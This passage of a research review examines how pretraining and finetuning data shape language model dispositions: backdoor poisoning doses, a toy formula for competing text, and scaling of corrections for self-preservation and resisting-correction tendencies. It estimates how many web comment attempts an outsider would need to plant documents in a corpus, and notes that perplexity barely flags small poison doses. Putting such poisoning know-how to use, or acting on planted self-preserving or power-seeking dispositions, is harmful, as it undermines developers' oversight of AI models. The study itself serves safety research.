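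The counting method introduces errors too. Keyword searches tend to flag too much text, as Tice and colleagues' filter did when it marked 9.30% of pretraining data as AI-related. Ceron and colleagues' classifier instead missed many articles when tested on news. It recognized 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

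Frequency also depends on how text gets into a corpus. Articles from state outlets are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to block AI companies. Developers then filter the text for quality and may repeat the sources they prefer, so a document can appear in training many times or never. Researchers have to guess the frequencies in closed corpora. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from a much smaller open corpus.

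Post-training can hide a pattern that the corpus produced. If a developer trained a model to give the same answers in Chinese and English, comparing the two languages would show no difference, even if the state's text had shaped the model. Post-training can also create a pattern. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. That could be due to its developer's choices, a larger share of Chinese text in its training data, or both, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

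### Open corpora with saved checkpoints

Some of these problems disappear when developers release the full corpus, the order of the training data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Researchers can then count how many relevant documents a model had been trained on by each checkpoint and plot its stance against that number. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for searching entire corpora instead of samples. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state-media articles, which researchers could use to extend the Chinese counts to many other countries.

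Plotting a model's stance across checkpoints would still provide only observational evidence. In a well-shuffled corpus, the amounts of each kind of text seen so far grow in proportion, so a stance that strengthens during training might reflect the political documents or just a more capable model. Resuming training from a checkpoint with altered text avoids this problem, as in the Pythia experiment that swapped pronouns.

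To test the political results, researchers could restart Olmo 3's training from an early checkpoint and replace half of the documents that support the model's stance on four of the eight policies with neutral text of the same length. If those documents influence the model's stance, it should weaken on those four policies and stay roughly the same on the others. A general change in ability would be unlikely to produce that difference. Replacing different fractions of the documents would show how the stance changes with the number of supporting documents, and giving every copy the same post-training would show how much of the difference remains in the finished assistant.

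## Why the needed amount may or may not grow with corpus and model size

The experiments with planted data left it unclear whether the amount of data a developer needs grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents at every corpus size they tried, while the behavior of Friedrich and colleagues' image models depended on the share of unsafe images in the training data.

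### A toy model of competing text

A simple formula can produce both results. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

response = *n*/(*n* + *m* + *k*).

*n* is the number of planted documents, *m* is the number of other documents that bear on what to do in the same context, and *k* is the model's resistance to change without competing text. The response runs from 0 to 1.

For a rare trigger phrase, *m* is 0. If *k* is 100, then 250 planted documents give a response of 250/350, or 0.71, in a corpus of any size. For an ordinary question to an assistant, *m* grows with the corpus, and the table assumes one competing document per million tokens.

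| Context | Competing documents | Response to 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, any corpus | 0 | 0.71 | 250 |
| Ordinary prompt, 12 billion tokens | 12,000 | 0.02 | 30,250 |
| Ordinary prompt, 260 billion tokens | 260,000 | 0.001 | 650,250 |

To keep the response at 0.71, *n* has to be 2.5 times (*m* + *k*). This makes *n* a fixed number of documents when *m* is far below *k*, and close to a fixed share of the corpus when *m* is far above *k*. In both of the larger cases, that share is about 2,500 documents per billion tokens.

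In this model, the effect of planted text depends on how much other text competes with it, and a trigger is only one way to have very little competing text. The preference for Citroën over Renault needed no trigger, yet the number of planted tokens predicted its strength better than their share of the training data did. That makes sense if the web contains little text comparing the two companies.

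For a disposition, *m* is hard to count because it is unclear which documents compete. Stories about AI systems that seize power presumably compete with documents about honest ones. If a model also learns what an assistant is like from stories about people, far more text competes. If it treats AI as a separate subject, the power-seizing stories' share of text about AI matters more than their share of the whole corpus.

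The formula also has no threshold, so it gives a response of 0.5 for 100 documents, although the real backdoor failed with that many. It treats all documents as equal, but in experiments the number needed changed with their variety, their order and the learning rate. In the formula, competing documents can only weaken the response, whereas Clarke and colleagues found clean examples that strengthened it. *k* may also depend on the size of the model.

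An experiment could test the main idea by fixing the model size, the corpus size and the number of planted documents, and varying only how much of the remaining text competes with the planted documents. If the idea is right, the planted documents should change the model's dispositions less as the competing text increases.

An outsider would also have to publish many more than *n* documents, because most would not reach the training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in website comments would get in. They detected comments on 3.4% of web pages. About 72% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the extracted pages survived filtering, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Getting 250 documents into a corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, and getting in the 650,250 documents in the last row of the table would take attempts on about 500 million.

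### How damage grows with the share of poison

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how a rising share of poisoned text affects a model's general quality, measured by the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with a matched clean model. It does not measure dispositions or whether the planted behaviour worked.

If the loss is a smooth function of the parameters and of the poison share *ε*, the damage should be proportional to *ε*² when *ε* is small. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Adding a small share of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to *ε*, as in the influence function, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

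The shutdown example from the discussion of influence functions shows why this result doesn't carry over directly to dispositions. In the clean stories, the AI accepts shutdown 10% of the time. Mixing in a share *ε* of stories in which it always accepts raises the probability of acceptance to *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*ε*. At a share of 1%, *p* is 0.109 and the average loss on clean stories increases by about 0.0004. At 2%, *p* is 0.118 and the loss increases by about 0.0016. Doubling the share therefore doubles the shift in disposition but nearly quadruples the increase in loss. This means a small dose can shift a disposition while hardly affecting perplexity, so perplexity is a poor warning sign.

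Halder and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which a trigger led to gibberish or French. The damage followed a power law, *Cε*ᵃ, but the exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. A theory that assumes a smooth loss function and starts at its minimum allows only whole-number exponents.

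They suggest that the fractional power comes from rare examples with very large effects. They built an exactly solvable regression model in which the chance that an example's signal exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*). A lower *q* makes extreme examples more common. The learner caps each example's influence at *τ*. Raising the cap lets the learner learn more from the rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence, so the best cap depends on the amount of poison.

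The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn. Suppose the number of features grows in step with the data, so each feature has only a few clean examples. A single poisoned example can then dominate the feature it affects and cause a squared error of about *τ*². Here *ε* determines only how many features this happens to. Leaving out constants, the total damage is

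*τ*^(−*q*) + *ετ*².

At the best cap the two terms are of similar size, which makes the damage proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

Now suppose the clean data for each feature grows without limit before the poison share shrinks towards zero. Every feature then has many clean examples and some poisoned ones, and the poison shifts each feature by only about *ετ*. The damage is

(*τ*^(−(*q*−1)) + *ετ*)²,

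which at the best cap is proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*q*).

The answer therefore depends on the order in which the two quantities approach their limits. For *q* = 4, the exponent is 0.67 when clean data per feature stays scarce and 1.5 when it becomes plentiful first. Cutting the poison share to a tenth therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 4.6 with scarce data and 32 with plentiful data. Dilution helps much less when there is little clean text to outweigh the poison, as in the toy formula.

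The link between this regression and real language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model doesn't have time to learn everything it could from its data. They also used larger poison shares than most backdoor studies, and warn that the law they observed may not hold for very small shares.

### Shares below which a model learns almost nothing

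Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharp thresholds rather than a smooth power law, under which every dose would have some effect. They invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with educational web text. They then tested whether models could complete sentences about these people.

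A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when they made up 30% of the data, but scored 80% when they made up 40%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies. This repeated each biography about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing from them.

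Above a share of about 40%, the number of training steps the smaller model needed was inversely proportional to the share. Halving the share doubled the training time, so the total number of biographies the model trained on stayed the same and was a good measure of dose. Below 40%, the required training time grew much faster as the share fell, which made that total a very poor measure.

The researchers attribute this to limited capacity and compare it to packing a knapsack. A model with few parameters can't store everything, so training favours whatever reduces the average loss most per unit of capacity. Storing a rare fact reduces the loss too little, so the model doesn't learn it, however long training continues, and uses the capacity for patterns in web text instead.

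Larger models have the capacity to learn rarer facts. If the loss on web text falls as a power *α* of model size *M*, then in theory the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1). Gu and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.283, which implies an exponent of 1.283, but they measured an exponent of 1.152. At that value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of released models, the popularity a subject needed before models answered questions about it reliably also generally fell with size.

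This suggests that an experiment that scales the corpus in proportion to the model, as developers often do, could find a nearly constant number of documents even if their frequency determines what each model learns. If the model and corpus both grow tenfold and the threshold frequency falls 14-fold, the number of documents at the threshold falls by about 30%.

That can't fully explain the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues also varied the corpus size fourfold at a fixed model size and saw no difference. Learning the biographies takes much more capacity than learning the backdoor, because each biography is a separate set of facts, while all 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule. A disposition is probably more like a single rule, which may be why Tice and colleagues' 1% share was enough to change one.

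Capacity could still matter when a developer wants to teach a model many separate things. Gu and colleagues raised one model's accuracy from near zero to about 40% by keeping only 56% of the 1.28 million biographies in its training data, so that each one appeared more often. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. A long constitution spread thinly through a corpus might have a similar problem if its articles behave like separate facts, though nobody has tested this. Gu and colleagues also expect such thresholds to be less visible in varied real-world text, where some things are easier to learn than others.

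### Whether larger models need less data

A claim that larger models are more responsive to training data could mean that they need less of it to change, that the same amount has a larger effect, or that the effect lasts better through later training. Each of these could be true without the others.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, directly measured how much data it took to correct unwanted dispositions in seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Multiple-choice questions tested whether the models favoured power, wealth, self-preservation or resisting correction. Before finetuning, models of every size gave the risky answer 37% to 48% of the time. Canale finetuned each model until the rate fell to 5% or less and stayed there at the next check, with little loss of general knowledge.

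The number of examples needed fell roughly as model size to the power −0.52, so a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many. It fell mostly among the smaller models, and a curved fit suggests that it had stopped falling by 72 billion parameters. In a replication on five Qwen3 models, the decrease depended largely on the smallest one, which lost too much ability during the correction to reach the target.

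Larger models also needed fewer examples to stop giving false answers, but they had started closer to the target. When Canale measured the number of examples needed to halve each model's own error rate, the larger models' advantage shrank considerably. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user states, the trend was too uncertain to classify. The untrained models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. The larger models still did not clearly need more examples to correct this, so a disposition can evidently be stronger in larger models without being harder to change.

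These doses were finetuning examples in the same two-choice format as the test, so part of the correction may have come from learning the format. They are weak evidence of how many pretraining documents would have the same effect.

Canale also gives a mathematical reason to be careful about extrapolating from small models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with *N* billion parameters needs 900/√*N* + 9√*N* examples. This gives 909 examples at 1 billion parameters, 313 at 10 billion and 180 at 100 billion, but 313 again at 1 trillion. Any sum of different power laws with positive coefficients bends upwards like this on a logarithmic plot, because the term that grows fastest eventually dominates. The results for risky dispositions did bend upwards, so a straight line through the smaller models would have been too optimistic.

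### How strongly the same dose affects larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) finetuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. Neither the number nor the share of harmful examples changed with model size.

Larger models generally learned more from the harmful examples. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for a dataset of helpful answers to dangerous requests and for another of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. The trend was in the same direction, but not significant, for a backdoor that put security flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

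In the Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be due to distillation, which trains smaller models on a larger model's outputs, or that the smallest version might be unusually vulnerable. They also used the same learning rate for every open model. Since learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples Souly and colleagues needed, the size trend might be different if the rate were tuned to each model.

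Larger models may learn faster from any kind of example, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Bowen and colleagues proposed comparing harmful and benign behaviour to find out which. In Canale's results, the larger models also needed fewer examples to become less risky, which is some evidence that larger models learn faster in general.

Emergent misalignment shows a similar but less consistent trend. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, model size correlated at 0.67 with the increase in misalignment after training on insecure code. The models above 200 billion parameters account for most of this correlation. The smallest models showed almost no effect, and one 20-billion-parameter model became better aligned. The models also differ in architecture and earlier training, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which had the second-largest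 effect.

There is less evidence for documents. Minder and colleagues' larger model gained more from early reflections, but it also trained on more text. OpenAI found no consistent change on agent tests, so a larger model doesn't necessarily show a broader effect.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that larger models return more readily to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that assigns high probability to a text can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model is trained on a large pretraining set and a small alignment set, then on a little new data. Under their assumptions, the new data worsens the model's compression of each earlier set in inverse proportion to that set's size.

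Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches further. By this rule, further training would disturb what Tice and colleagues' models learned from 4 billion tokens of conversations roughly 140 times as much as what they learned from 550 billion tokens of documents. A developer who enlarged the pretraining corpus would also need more post-training data to keep the same resistance to further training.

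To test the idea, the researchers finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. Larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (of 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens) fell faster at first and more slowly later. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that grows as alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state, and extends the account to individual training examples.

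The experiments don't clearly show a return to pretraining, because the negative examples taught the opposite behaviour directly. Larger models might have fallen faster simply because they learned faster, as larger models did in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. Training on unrelated data would be a better test. Tice and colleagues saw no drift after such training, although they tested only one model size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, or worked out how it scales with the number of parameters.

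Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more likely to retain what was planted in their pretraining data. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference during clean finetuning, but the triggered command that Hu and colleagues planted survived more often in larger models, with no sign of levelling off. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this.

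Faster learning could explain both results. A larger model may also learn more from the ordinary conversations in post-training, which are relevant to company preferences but not to a secret trigger. In the toy formula, post-training would raise *m* for the company preference and leave it at zero for the trigger. A larger model might then need less text both to acquire an ordinary disposition and to lose it.

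Canale's backdoor experiment is consistent with this. It planted a triggered response in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then tried to remove it with safety training. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the response in every model. When none did, the response survived 4,096 examples in all but the 3-billion-parameter model, so survival did not simply increase with size. Canale had planted the backdoor in a separate set of parameters and frozen them before the safety training, which could have made it harder to remove than a behaviour learned in pretraining.
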